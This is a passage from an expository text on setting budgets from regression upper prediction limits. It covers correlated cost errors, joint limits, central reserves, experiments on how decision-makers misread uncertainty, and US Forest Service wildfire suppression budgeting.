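The k term comes from the departments' own variances, and the k(k − 1)ρ term comes from the covariances between pairs of departments. With ten independent departments, the standard deviation of the total is 7.33 × √10 = 23.2. The sum of ten errors is close to normal, so the 90% margin is about 1.282 × 23.2, or 30. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 7.33 × √37 = 44.6 and the margin is about 57.

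| Correlation between departments | 90% margin for the total | Level of the total if each department budgets at P80 | Level of the total if each department budgets at P90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 41 | 96% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 57 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 85% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 79% | 90% |

GAO's *Cost Contingency*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, cites research showing that budgeting every program at its 80th percentile can put the total budget above the 95th percentile for the whole portfolio. For the ten departments, the total exceeds the 95th percentile at a correlation of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

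Correlation also limits how much adding departments can reduce the margin each one needs. A hundred departments would need a margin of only about 0.9 each if their errors were independent, but 5.2 each if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. That is only slightly less than the 5.7 each that ten departments need at the same correlation.

The normal approximation is less reliable when the total covers only a few departments and their costs are very skewed. *Taking the Next Step* (Kanick, Druker and colleagues, 2008) describes a simulation for such cases. For each regression, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the cost at that percentile of the prediction distribution. For example, a draw of 0.90 for the department gives a cost of 228.9. The computer adds up the costs, repeats the draws and the addition thousands of times, and reads the limit from the distribution of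 totals. The planner can make the costs correlated by correlating the random draws.

### What makes costs move together

Costs are correlated when something affects several of them at once. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* gives the example of a contractor whose productivity affects many parts of a project. For the ten departments, the shared cause might be inflation, a pay settlement or a flu outbreak.

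The shared shock can be small. A correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of each department's forecast variance comes from the shared source, so the shared shock has a standard deviation of 7.33 × √0.3, or about 4.0, which is less than 2% of a budget of 220. In the total for ten departments, the shared parts add up to a standard deviation of about 40, while the independent parts partly cancel and have a combined standard deviation of about 19.

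A shared workload forecast can have a much larger effect. If all ten departments rely on one growth forecast, it may be wrong by the same number of calls for each, typically a thousand. Their cost errors then have a correlation of 0.71, because workload error accounts for 71% of the cost variance. Cost errors can also be negatively correlated, for example when callers switch from one department to another.

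A planner can look for correlation by adding up the ten departments' residuals for each past year. If the errors are independent, the yearly totals will vary much less than they would if the departments moved together. Ten totals give only a rough estimate and can't reflect a kind of shock that hasn't happened yet. Where there is no better information, the *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* recommends a correlation of 0.3, although it cites other work that supports 0.25 or 0.45. Assuming any of these values is safer than assuming zero, which is usually optimistic.

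Assuming zero correlation also lets a planner reduce the apparent risk by splitting a budget into more lines. The handbook's example is a driver who fills half the tank in the morning and the other half in the afternoon. If the two purchases were independent, the uncertainty in the fuel bill would fall from 25% to 18%. But the driver buys both halves at the same station on the same day, so the uncertainty stays at 25%.

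Smart (2009), in *The Portfolio Effect And The Free Lunch*, argues that the savings from pooling are largely a myth for NASA, the US space agency. If ten projects have independent, normally distributed costs, funding each at its 61% confidence level gives 80% confidence in the total budget. Smart also used the cost growth of 112 past NASA missions, which averaged 53% and reached 385% for the Hubble Space Telescope. With similarly skewed costs, each project needed funding at its 74.7% confidence level to give the same confidence in the total, or 77% if the costs had a correlation of 0.2.

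These percentages understate the savings, because cost rises steeply between the 75th and 80th percentiles of a very skewed distribution. On Smart's figures, pooling the ten skewed projects would cut their combined budget by about 14% compared with funding each at 80%. In the normal example the saving is 13%, falling to about 8% with a correlation of 0.2, which is still worth having. Smart's warning that correlations change is a stronger objection. When money is short across a whole program, costs may rise in all its projects at once, so the correlation may be highest when the organisation most needs the errors to cancel.

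### When every limit has to hold

A 90% limit for the total allows some departments to overrun as long as others have enough unused money to cover them. Budgeting so that no department overruns requires every department's separate limit to hold. If the ten departments' forecast errors are independent, the chance that all ten 90% limits hold is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The Bonferroni adjustment divides the permitted chance of failure among the limits. The chance that at least one of g limits fails can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing. So if each limit fails with probability α/g, all g hold with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the correlation between them. For an upper limit, the multiplier is the t quantile for 1 − α/g. Course notes from NJIT use 1 − α/(2g) because they cover two-sided intervals.

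For a 90% chance that the department's budgets suffice in both years, each year needs a 95% limit. These limits are 221.3 and 231.8, which add up to 453.1, compared with a limit of 444.2 for the two-year total. For the same chance that all ten departments' budgets suffice, each department needs a 99% limit, with a margin of 2.896 × 6.35 = 18.4. The combined margin is 184, more than three times the pooled margin at a correlation of 0.3. According to NJIT's notes, the intervals may become too wide to be useful if there are enough predictions.

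Notes from UNM give another multiplier, Scheffé's, which is the square root of the product of g and a quantile of the F distribution. For two-sided 90% intervals covering both years, it is 2.50, compared with 2.31 for Bonferroni. Both guarantee the coverage, so the planner can use the smaller one.

Few budgets need this much protection. If the departments can't share money and each dollar of overrun does the same harm wherever it occurs, the cost-ratio rule applies to each department separately. Ten ordinary 90% limits are then right when the ratio is nine. A joint limit makes sense when a single overrun in any department harms the whole organisation.

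### Padding every budget or holding one reserve

When money can move between budgets, the organisation can either add a margin to every budget and collect what is left over, or give each department its point forecast and hold one central reserve. Both methods can in principle use the same pooled margin, but unused money is hard to collect in practice. Bitten and Hunt (2017) point out in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting* that a project manager with extra money tends to find a use for it, such as another test. Pooling then fails because nothing is left for the projects that overrun.

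A central reserve reduces this problem, though departments that come in below 220 may still spend or keep the difference. If they do, the reserve has to cover every overrun without their unspent money. With independent errors, it would have to rise from 30 to about 46. With a correlation of 0.3, it would rise only from 57 to about 60, because most departments overrun in a bad year and leave little unspent money to collect. Either way, the reserve is well below the 89 needed to pad every budget.

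NASA uses a version of this arrangement. It budgets each project at the 70% confidence level but gives the project manager only enough for the 50% level, and headquarters controls the difference. Bitten and Hunt simulated a portfolio of 25 small, medium and large missions under various budgeting and funding rules. With budgets at 70%, most measures of cost and progress were best when projects were funded at 40% to 50%. However, projects that received less money more often exceeded the cost growth limit that triggers a report to Congress. For a portfolio of identical missions, the best combination was a 55% budget and 40% funding, so NASA's percentages aren't a general rule. The simulation also assumes that money given to one project can't be moved to another, and part of the reserve's advantage comes from that assumption.

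Whoever controls the reserve should rank above the departments that draw on it and be able to refuse their requests. If head office covers every overrun automatically, managers have less reason to control costs. A small charge for each dollar drawn would discourage careless requests. The reserve also has to pay out quickly. GAO notes that emergency funding can take many months to obtain and that the delay can raise costs. A department that can't wait should keep a small margin of its own.

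### Dividing the reserve among the parts

Sometimes an organisation has to assign all the money to individual budgets, perhaps because its accounts have no line for a general reserve. The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* gives a simple method:

1. Choose the highest level at which managers can move money between the parts.
2. Find the upper limit for the total at that level, and the separate upper limits for its parts.
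3. Add up the parts' limits and subtract the limit for the total.
4. Reduce each part's limit by a share of this excess, in proportion to its standard deviation.

In the development phase of the handbook's missile program, the parts' 80% limits add up to $170.5 million, while the limit for the phase as a whole is $163.2 million. Software has 37% of the summed standard deviations, so its budget falls by 37% of the $7.3 million excess, from $60.1 million to $57.3 million. The handbook treats development and production separately because managers can't move money between them. Their two 80% limits add up to about $382 million, so separate budgets require about $6 million more than the $376 million limit for the whole program.

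Dividing the margin in proportion to standard deviation is easy to explain, but it assigns too much to small, independent parts. Suppose two departments have independent errors with standard deviations of 5 and 20. Their pooled 90% margin is 26.4, and the smaller department's share is a fifth of it, or 5.3. Removing that department would reduce the margin by only 0.8. If the margin were divided in proportion to each department's contribution to the total variance, the smaller department's share would be 1.6. When errors are correlated, a department's contribution is its own variance plus its covariances with the others.

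Because the ten departments are identical, each would receive a tenth of the pooled margin under either method. At a correlation of 0.3, each budget would be 225.7, which is a P80 budget for one department. The total would be enough in 90% of years, but on average two of the ten departments would overrun each year, so head office would still need authority to move money between them.

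## Reporting the forecast to the people who set the budget

The planner who calculates an upper limit rarely makes the final decision on the budget. Head office approves it, usually after reading a page or two of results. Several experiments have tested how people judge uncertainty from such results and what they then decide.

### Economists and the standard regression table

In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth (2010) gave academic economists the results of an invented regression. They wrote to 3,013 faculty members worldwide, and 257 completed the survey. X was a costly choice and Y was the payoff. The line fitted to 1,000 observations was Y = 0.32 + 1.001X, with a standard error of 0.033 for the slope and an R² of 0.50.

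Like most tables in economics journals, this one left out s. Of 111 linear regression studies that Soyer and Hogarth checked in four leading journals, only 10 reported it. The economists could still work it out from the standard deviation of Y, which was 40.78:

s = 40.78 × √(1 − 0.50) = 29.

They then answered four questions:

1. How large must X be for a 95% chance that Y is above zero? (About 47.)
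2. How large must X be for a 95% chance of a higher Y than someone with X = 0? (About 67.)
3. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.936 to 1.067. If X = 1, what is the chance that Y is above 0.936? (51%.)
4. If X = 1, what is the chance that Y is above 1.001? (50%.)

For the first answer, the line has to be 1.645 × 29, or 47.7, above zero. The second answer is larger because both people's payoffs vary, so their difference has a standard deviation of 29√2, or 41. In the third, the chance is close to even because the gap between 0.936 and the fitted value is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 29.

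Some economists saw the table alone, some also saw a scatter plot and the value of s, and some saw only the plot. Half of each group had a noisier data set, with an R² of 0.25 and an s of 51. For that data set, the first two answers were 82 and 116.

| What the economists saw | R² | Question 1: answered below 10 | Question 2: answered below 10 | Question 3: answered above 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
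| Table | 0.50 | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Table | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| Table, plot and s | 0.50 | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| Table, plot and s | 0.25 | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| Plot only | 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Plot only | 0.25 | 7% | 15% | 7% |

With X = 10, the chance of a positive payoff is only 64%. Someone who allowed for the uncertainty in the fitted line but forgot the scatter would answer about 3 to the first question, so the low answers seem to come from using a confidence interval for the mean instead of a prediction interval. Between 84% and 93% of each group answered the fourth question correctly. Soyer and Hogarth take this to mean that respondents were paying attention, but someone who ignored the scatter would also give the correct answer, 50%.

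The economists who saw only the plot took about six minutes on average, while those who saw only the table took about eleven. Many in the plot-only group complained that they could only guess without the coefficients. Among those who had a table, seniority and frequent use of regression made no difference to accuracy. Econometricians did better, with 51% answering correctly compared with 35% overall.

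Only 9% of those invited took part, so the error rates may not hold for economists in general. The differences between formats are more reliable, because Soyer and Hogarth assigned the formats in rotation down an alphabetical list of names. The mistake also looks unusually bad in their example, because with 1,000 observations the fitted line is almost exact. At the average X, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.8 and the prediction interval is ±57. For the department at 12 thousand calls, the intervals are ±9.0 and ±14.6.

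A large sample also makes the plot easier to use. Samuels (2012), in *A closer look at "How economists get tripped up by statistics"*, re-created the data, counted points on the plot and got about 50 for the first question. The formula first gave 56 because Samuels had used a two-sided 95% interval; with a one-sided limit, it gave 47. The department's ten points are too few to find a 90% limit by counting.

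### The commentaries and later experiments

The survey appeared in a journal as *The illusion of predictability* (2012), with commentaries. Armstrong (2011), in *Illusions in Regression Analysis*, wants software to report accuracy on held-out data by default and to put the traditional statistics behind a button with a warning label. He recalls that the economist Milton Friedman once fitted a regression to wartime data on turbine-blade alloys. The regression had a high R² and predicted that two new alloys would last several hundred hours. One broke in the laboratory after about two hours, and the other after about three.

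Armstrong also recommends confidence intervals over significance tests. He cites an experiment in which 95% of the researchers who thought in terms of confidence intervals reached correct conclusions, compared with 40% of those who relied on significance. His advice may be good for judging whether an effect exists, but it doesn't help with a budget. Soyer and Hogarth's third question included a confidence interval, and most economists who had the table treated the interval's lower end as a near-certain minimum for the outcome. The journal also published a commentary by Stephen Ziliak, *Visualizing uncertainty* (2012), and a reply by Hogarth and Soyer (2012).

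Researchers have found the same confusion outside economics. In the first experiment of *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants saw either 95% confidence intervals or 95% prediction intervals for a treatment. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated its effect and were willing to pay more for it. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants greatly overestimated treatment effects when charts showed only the uncertainty in an average, and judged them more accurately when charts also showed the spread of individual outcomes.

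A planner can probably include the regression table along with the spread, since adding the spread helped in these experiments, even though the plot-only results might suggest leaving the table out. But the participants were judging treatments, not setting budgets.

### Intervals and production decisions

Understanding the uncertainty doesn't guarantee a good decision. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked participants to set next week's production for a series of products. Underproducing by one unit cost either twice or half as much as overproducing by one unit. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval.

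The intervals didn't improve the decisions, and they made participants less likely to adjust production properly for the unequal costs. One possible reason is that an interval doesn't mark the best quantity. When shortages cost twice as much as surpluses, the best quantity is the one with a two-thirds chance of covering demand. With normal errors, this quantity lies 22% of the way from the forecast to the top of a 95% interval, or 64% of the way to the top of a 50% interval.

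The stakes in this experiment were fairly low. With normal errors and a two-to-one cost ratio, completely ignoring the unequal costs raises the expected cost by only about 10%. At the department's ratio of nine, budgeting at the point forecast more than doubles the expected cost. People might pay more attention when the costs differ this much, but the experiment didn't test that.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simple rule of thumb for using intervals, and calculate that it would give nearly optimal decisions with 85% intervals. To see how a rule could work best at about that width, suppose a manager takes the best budget level, a/(a + b), and goes that fraction of the way from the lower limit to the upper one. This treats every value in the interval as equally likely. With normal errors, the rule is exact for an 80% interval when a/b is two, an 84% interval when it is four, and an 89%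 interval when it is nine, so 85% is a reasonable compromise.

For the department, the 85% interval is 209.9 to 230.1. Nine-tenths of the way across is 228.1, close to the P90 budget of 228.9.

| Interval used with the rule | Budget if a/b = 2 | Budget if a/b = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 221.5 | 223.6 |
| 85% | 223.4 | 228.1 |
| 95% | 224.9 | 231.7 |
| Best budget | 222.8 | 228.9 |

The rule fails when the costs are extremely unequal, because the budget it gives can never exceed the top of the interval. At a cost ratio of 99, it gives 229.9, but the best budget is 238.4. A planner who has the regression output should calculate the correct limit directly and give head office that number.

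Joslyn and Savelli (2021) report in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* that people in their laboratory's weather forecasting experiments made better economic decisions when given numerical statements of uncertainty than when given single-value forecasts. They also found that numbers convey likelihood better than verbal expressions do. A probability for a specific event, such as frost tonight, may be easier to act on than a range.

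### Best-case and worst-case scenarios

Planners sometimes describe a good year and a bad year instead of giving an interval. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports a test of this with 68 business students. The students saw 20 weeks of demand for six products, forecast demand for the next week, and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the products. One group saw only the past demand. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, such as good reviews and a dispute with a supplier. The scenarios used mild language for one of these groups and strong language for the other.

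Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The students' forecasts were off by an average of 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mild scenarios, and 23.4 with strong ones. Students given scenarios also made worse production decisions, and expected sales fell from 665 units to 628 with mild scenarios and 643 with strong ones.

The students already gave too much weight to the latest week, and the scenarios made this worse. When demand had just been high, they apparently believed the optimistic story and discounted the other one. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness at more than 4 out of 5.

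The scenarios didn't make the students less overconfident, either. Each student estimated the chance that demand would be within 5% of the forecast, and the researchers calculated the standard deviation this implied. It was too low in 402 of 408 cases. Students without scenarios answered as if the standard deviation was about 5 for every product, when it was 12.5 for half the products and 25 for the rest. A commercial forecasting program, using the same 20 weeks of data, slightly overestimated both standard deviations. Head office should therefore get a calculated interval instead of judging the likely range for itself.

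These scenarios contained no useful information, so attention to them could only hurt. A real warning, for example that overtime starts at 10 thousand calls, is useful. But strong wording had no more effect than mild wording, which suggests that people have trouble turning a description into a number. A planner who mentions a risk should therefore say how many dollars it could add to the cost.

### What to put in the report

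The report should begin with the recommended budget and the chance that it will be too small. "There is a 1-in-10 chance that next year's cost will exceed this budget" is clearer than "P90" or "upper prediction limit". The weather experiments support stating the chance as a number, but the choice of wording is a matter of judgement.

The sentence that reports the forecast has to be about next year's cost. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* warns that people may take a 97% probability that a drug works better on average as a 97% probability that it will help a particular patient. Similarly, if the department reported a confidence interval for the mean, the people who set the budget might take it as a range for next year's cost.

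Next, the planner should list a higher and a lower budget, each with its chance of an overrun. No experiment described here tested such a list. The reason for providing one is that participants did badly when they had to turn an interval and two costs into a decision themselves. The planner should therefore do that arithmetic and state the cost ratio so that head office can challenge it.

The report should also have a chart of individual outcomes, which is the advice with the strongest experimental support (Soyer and Hogarth; Zhang and colleagues). Ten past years are too few to show a 1-in-10 risk, so the planner can add twenty dots at 12 thousand calls, placed at the 2.5th, 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th percentile of the forecast distribution. Readers can then judge the risk by counting the dots above each budget. Two lie above 228.9, four above the P80 budget and one above the P95 budget.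 The twenty dots are an untested adaptation, though Soyer and Hogarth similarly propose giving readers simulation tools to experience the range of outcomes. If the chart has a shaded band, it should be the prediction interval.

Finally, the planner should name the main risks that the interval leaves out and put a dollar figure on each. The experiments offer only indirect support for this advice. Omitting these risks from the report would make the 90% figure look more certain than it is. But a long list could distract readers, as the scenarios did, so two or three risks that could change the decision are enough.

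### A model statement

For the department, the statement could read:

> The department recommends a budget of $229,000 for next year's service calls. If 12,000 calls come in and costs follow the pattern of the past ten years, this budget has a 1-in-10 chance of running short. If it does, the shortfall will average about $4,000. A budget equal to the forecast cost of $220,000 would have an even chance of running short. The chance would be about 1 in 5 with $226,000 and 1 in 20 with $232,000. The recommendation assumes that a dollar of overrun does nine times as much harm as a dollar left unused. On average, about $9,000 will be left over. These figures do not allow for two risks. First, each additional 1,000 calls would add about $10,000. If the call forecast is typically off by 1,000, a budget with the same 1-in-10 risk would be about $236,000. Second, the department has never handled more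 than 10,000 calls in a year. If the extra calls require overtime, the cost could be about $10,000 higher.

If the department has compared its past call forecasts with the calls that came in and found they were typically off by a thousand calls, it should recommend $236,000 in the first sentence. A busy reader may remember only the first number, so that number should be a budget that covers the risk the department has measured.

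Head office should also agree in advance on how it will judge the results. If the department budgets at P90 for ten years and its forecasts are sound, there is about a 65% chance of at least one overrun, assuming the years are independent. A single overrun is therefore no reason to blame the planner. The chance of three or more overruns is only about 7%, so that many would be a good reason to re-examine the model.

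## Wildfire suppression budgets in the United States

The US Forest Service has faced the same problem as the department, but on a much larger scale. It asks Congress for money to fight wildfires long before anyone knows how bad the season will be, and it can't stop fighting them when the money runs out. Its economists have used regressions to forecast these costs and have estimated what different budgeting errors would cost.

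### The ten-year average

For many years the Forest Service requested the average of its last ten years of suppression costs, adjusted for inflation. Those costs were old by the time the money was needed, as *Forecasting Wildfire Suppression Expenditures for the United States Forest Service* (Abt, Prestemon and Gebert, 2008) describes. Fiscal 2007 began in October 2006, but the agency started on its budget in June 2005, before that summer's fires, so the average covered fiscal 1995 to 2004. The midpoint of that period is seven and a half years before the midpoint of fiscal 2007.

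This delay mattered because costs were rising. In California the trend was about 6.6% a year after inflation, and at that rate an average this old is more than a third too low. The Forest Service ran short nearly every year from the mid-1990s. It covered the gap with money from its other programs, such as forest management and research, and with extra funds from Congress. Congress only sometimes repaid the other programs, so they could lose funding partway through a year.

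### Ten regional regressions

Abt and colleagues fitted ten equations, one for each of the agency's nine regions and one for its national offices and research stations. Each equation predicts a year's cost from a time trend, and most also use costs from up to eight earlier years. The equations don't use weather or the area burned, because a planner would also have to forecast those two or three years ahead. Seven predict the logarithm of cost, since costs in those regions were skewed. The trend was upward and statistically significant in all ten.

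The equations were estimated from little data. The records began in 1977, so an equation that used costs from the previous eight years had only about 21 usable years. The equation for Montana and northern Idaho has ten coefficients and an R² of 0.41, but its adjusted R², which allows for the number of coefficients, is slightly negative. By that measure, it predicts no better than the region's average cost. California's equation has an R² of 0.92, mostly because of a separate term for fiscal 1998, when an accounting adjustment made the region's recorded cost negative. Without that year, the trend accounts for only about half of the variation.

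Abt and colleagues simulated the distribution of the national total by drawing random coefficients and random errors for all ten equations, keeping the correlations between them, and adding up the regional costs. The resulting ranges are prediction intervals because they include the scatter of individual years, although the researchers call them confidence intervals.

The table shows their forecasts from data available in October 2005, in millions of dollars of the year concerned.

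| | Fiscal 2007 | Fiscal 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget based on the ten-year average | about 741 | 911 (requested) |
| Point forecast | 1,015 | 1,197 |
| Median forecast | 1,096 | 1,262 |
| Mean forecast | 1,242 | 1,417 |
| 90% interval | 507 to 2,469 | 641 to 2,701 |
| Actual spending, narrower count | 1,150 | 1,163 |
| Actual spending, full count | 1,374 | 1,459 |

The budget figures come from Kimbell (2007), who told Congress as head of the Forest Service that the $911 million request was 23% above the 2007 level. The full counts of spending are in the Forest Service's *Fire and Aviation Management Fiscal Year 2007 in Review* (2008) and *Fire and Aviation Management Fiscal Year 2008 Accountability Report* (2009). The narrower count for 2007 comes from the National Interagency Fire Center's *Federal Firefighting Costs (Suppression Only)*. The one for 2008 comes from a follow-up paper,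 Abt, Prestemon and Gebert's *Wildfire Suppression Cost Forecasts for the US Forest Service* (2009), and excludes $296 million of additional fire expenses. The narrower count is probably the fairer comparison, because the follow-up paper uses it to check its forecast.

By either count, spending in both years was well inside the 90% interval and fairly close to the median. This is only weak evidence that the intervals were sound, because they were so wide that few outcomes could have fallen outside them.

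Spending did fall outside a narrower interval from a different model. In August 2007, less than two months before the fiscal year ended, the Forest Service expected to spend between $1.4 billion and $1.75 billion. It spent $1.37 billion, which was below the model's 1st percentile. The Forest Service credited its cost controls, but the interval may simply have been too narrow.

### Budgeting at the top of the interval

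The top of the 90% interval for fiscal 2007, $2,469 million, is a 95% upper limit. A budget of that size would have left about $1.1 billion unused, even on the full count of spending. That was roughly a quarter of the agency's discretionary budget, the part Congress sets each year. If the forecast distribution was right, the average unused amount would have been about $1.25 billion. By the cost-ratio rule, such a budget makes sense only if a dollar of overrun does 19 times as much harm as an unused dollar.

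The actual budgets were far too low by the same standard. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost is normally distributed, fits the published percentiles well. Under that distribution, the $741 million budget for 2007 and the $911 million request for 2008 each had only about a 20% chance of being enough. A budget at that level, called P20, is right when an unused dollar costs four times as much as a dollar of overrun.

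During 2007 Congress added $370 million for suppression, but the agency still had to take $100 million from other programs. In 2008 it made three such transfers, totalling $260 million.

### Were the regressions more accurate?

Abt and colleagues compared their regression forecasts with the ten-year average by leaving out each year in turn. They measured error by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For fiscal 1991 to 2005, the error two years ahead was $346 million for the regressions and $376 million for the ten-year average, in 2003 dollars. Three years ahead, the errors were $337 million and $413 million.

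None of these differences was statistically significant. With only fifteen years of data, one method's mean squared error had to be about 2.5 times the other's for the difference to be significant, and the largest ratio here was 1.5. The test could easily have missed a real advantage. On the other hand, leaving out one year at a time favours the regressions. To forecast 1995, for example, the equations could use costs from 1996 to 2005, which no planner would have had at the time.

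The 2009 paper added drought measures and ocean conditions such as El Niño, and reported significantly better forecasts. For forecasts one year ahead, the typical error was $369 million with the ten-year average and $145 million with the regressions, a 60% reduction. The reductions were 40% two years ahead and 35% three years ahead. The one-year forecast for fiscal 2008 was $1.151 billion, $12 million below the actual cost.

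Those gains may be somewhat overstated, because Abt and colleagues chose the variables using all the years before leaving any out. They also made their most accurate forecast too late for the budget, in November 2007, after fiscal 2008 had begun and nine months after the agency had published its request. At the three-year lead that a budget request requires, the 95% interval for fiscal 2010 was still $478 million to $3,027 million in 2004 dollars.

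Prestemon, Abt and Gebert (2008) found in *Suppression cost forecasts in advance of wildfire seasons* that a spring forecast was statistically no better than one made the previous fall.

### Which budget would have been cheapest

In the 2008 study, Abt and colleagues also compared the losses that would have resulted from using different forecasts as budgets. They assigned a cost to each dollar of overrun and each unused dollar, and added up the losses for fiscal 1991 to 2005. They first set the regression budget at the median forecast, then looked for the chance of an overrun that would have given the lowest total loss.

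| Relative cost of the two errors | Loss with regression median ($ millions) | Loss with ten-year average ($ millions) | Best chance of an overrun in the simulation | Best chance under the cost-ratio rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 4,424 | 4,433 | 44.3% | 50% |
| A dollar of overrun costs twice as much | 7,104 | 8,274 | 35.6% | 33.3% |
| An unused dollar costs twice as much | 6,128 | 5,024 | 64.5% | 66.7% |

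The simulated percentages are close to the rule's. They needn't match exactly, because the rule assumes that the forecast distribution is right, while the simulated percentages are those that would have worked best in fifteen particular years. One year is 6.7% of that record, more than any gap in the table.

For fiscal 2007, a budget of about $1.3 billion would have had a 35.6% chance of an overrun, and a budget of about $920 million a 64.5% chance. Both figures are well above the $741 million the agency had. When overruns were the costlier error, choosing the level cut the regression loss by 13%, from $7,104 million to $6,199 million, compared with 4% when unused money was costlier and 1% when the costs were equal.

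Over the fifteen years, the ten-year average would have produced about $3.8 billion of overruns and $0.6 billion of unused money, compared with about $2.7 billion and $1.7 billion for the regression medians. Its low budgets are a large part of why the ten-year average does well when unused money is expensive, but they don't fully explain it. Lowering the regression budget to its best level still leaves a loss of $5,906 million, more than the $5,024 million for the ten-year average.

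### The case for stable requests

Congress may also care how much the request changes from year to year. Abt and colleagues note that, in most years, the Forest Service's total budget changed by less than 6% after inflation. If the total can't grow much, a sudden increase in the fire request has to come out of other programs. With a better forecast, those cuts would come at the beginning of the year instead of the middle. Managers would have more warning, but they would lose the money even if the expected fires didn't occur.

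From 1991 to 2005, the yearly changes in the ten-year average added up to $629 million, compared with $1,320 million for the regressions. If a dollar of change counts as much as a dollar of overrun or a dollar of unused money, the ten-year average has the lower total loss, $5,062 million against $5,744 million. If a dollar of overrun counts twice as much as an unused dollar, the regressions have the lower total loss unless a dollar of change counts more than about 1.7 times as much as an unused dollar.

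Abt and colleagues suggest that the agency may have kept using the ten-year average because over-budgeting or unstable requests are very costly. But adding the same margin to the average every year would have raised the budget without making it more variable, so Congress didn't have to choose between a stable budget and an adequate one.

### The FLAME account

Congress first tried a separate reserve, created by the FLAME Act of 2009, for large fires and for years when regular suppression money ran out. The act also required the agencies to send Congress regular cost forecasts. According to *Wildfire Management* (Bracmort 2013), the forecasts came from regression models using weather and climate, but the ten-year average still determined the budget request.

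The FLAME reserve was too small. In fiscal 2012 it gave the Forest Service $315 million, and Congress later had to appropriate another $400 million to repay the programs the agency had drawn on. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund* (2026) reports that the Forest Service used up its FLAME money every year except 2016. The agency took money from other accounts in 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2017.

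Some of the official forecasts were also too low, including two that the Forest Service made in July, with less than three months of the fiscal year left. The forecasts below come from the agency's July 2017 letter to Congress, its July 2018 letter and its March 2021 forecast. The costs are from the National Interagency Fire Center. All figures are in billions of dollars and cover only the Forest Service.

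| Fiscal year | Median forecast | 90% interval | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 1.560 | 1.120 to 1.999 | 2.410 |
| 2018 | 1.650 | 1.212 to 2.088 | 2.615 |
| 2021 | 1.161 | 0.674 to 1.645 | 3.741 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the reported figures may include some shared costs and staff pay that the models leave out. If those came to around $500 million a year, they would explain most or all of the excess over the upper limit in 2017 and 2018. They would explain only part of the $2.1 billion excess in 2021, although the Forest Service also reorganised its accounts that year. Three expensive years aren't enough to judge how often the intervals failed overall, but they show that a budget at the 95% limit could be far too small.

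### The reserve fund since 2020

In 2018 Congress created a much larger reserve, the Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund, which the Forest Service shares with the Department of the Interior. It became available in fiscal 2020 with a limit of $2.25 billion, rising by $100 million a year. The agencies can use it only after their regular suppression money runs out, and unspent money carries over to the next year. Congress must first provide a base amount, which is fixed at the ten-year average reported in fiscal 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service.

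For fiscal 2026, the base was $1.395 billion and the reserve was $2.85 billion, for a total of about $4.2 billion. The Forest Service's *Economic risks* puts the two agencies' average suppression cost over the previous decade at $2.9 billion a year, so the total is almost one and a half times that average.

From 2012 to 2021, the agencies' combined yearly costs ranged from $1.5 billion to $4.389 billion, with the peak in 2021. The 2026 base alone would have fallen short in all ten years. The base and the reserve together would have covered nine of the ten years, all but 2021. That looks like a P90 budget, but ten years are too few to tell, and these costs are not adjusted for inflation.

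The carryover rule adds protection. In 2021 the base and new reserve money came to $3.745 billion, about $640 million less than the reported cost. But if all the reported costs counted against these funds, the $2.274 billion spent in 2020 would have left almost $1.4 billion of the 2020 reserve, more than enough to cover the gap.

Congress also placed the reserve outside the usual limits on annual spending, so it didn't have to come out of other programs' budgets. Together with the carryover rule, this means that budgeting more than is needed does much less harm, which justifies a higher budget than the old system did.

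Taxpayers for Common Sense points out that the fund does nothing to discourage the agencies from fighting fires at any cost, and that the agencies haven't consistently published the required reports on how they use it. The Forest Service can also still legally take money from other programs.

Suppression costs will probably keep rising. In *Wildfire, Suppression, and Federal Spending, 2020–2100*, Prestemon, Kay and colleagues (2026) modelled ten possible future climates and found that spending rose in all of them. The median increase, after inflation, was 0.87% a year for the Forest Service and 0.65% for the Interior Department. The Forest Service's middle estimate is a combined $3.9 billion a year by 2050, in 2022 dollars. A total of $4.2 billion would then barely cover an average year, even without inflation.

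### After fiscal 2027

The reserve fund expires at the end of fiscal 2027, in September. *Forest Service nears a return to 'fire borrowing' unless Congress acts* (Heller, 2026) reported in January that lawmakers had not agreed how or when to extend it. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Passes Wildfire Funding Bill* describes a bill that would provide the maximum reserve of $2.95 billion for fiscal 2027.

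The Trump administration has proposed moving all federal wildfire work, including the reserve, into a single agency within the Interior Department. Congress left this plan out of the fiscal 2026 budget but ordered a feasibility study. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *U.S. Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (2026) notes that access to the reserve depends on a minimum appropriation to the Forest Service's own fire account, an account the merger would abolish.

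If the reserve expires and Congress leaves the base at $1.395 billion, the agencies will need emergency funds or transfers from other programs even in a fairly mild year.

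## Upper limits in the budgets of large public projects

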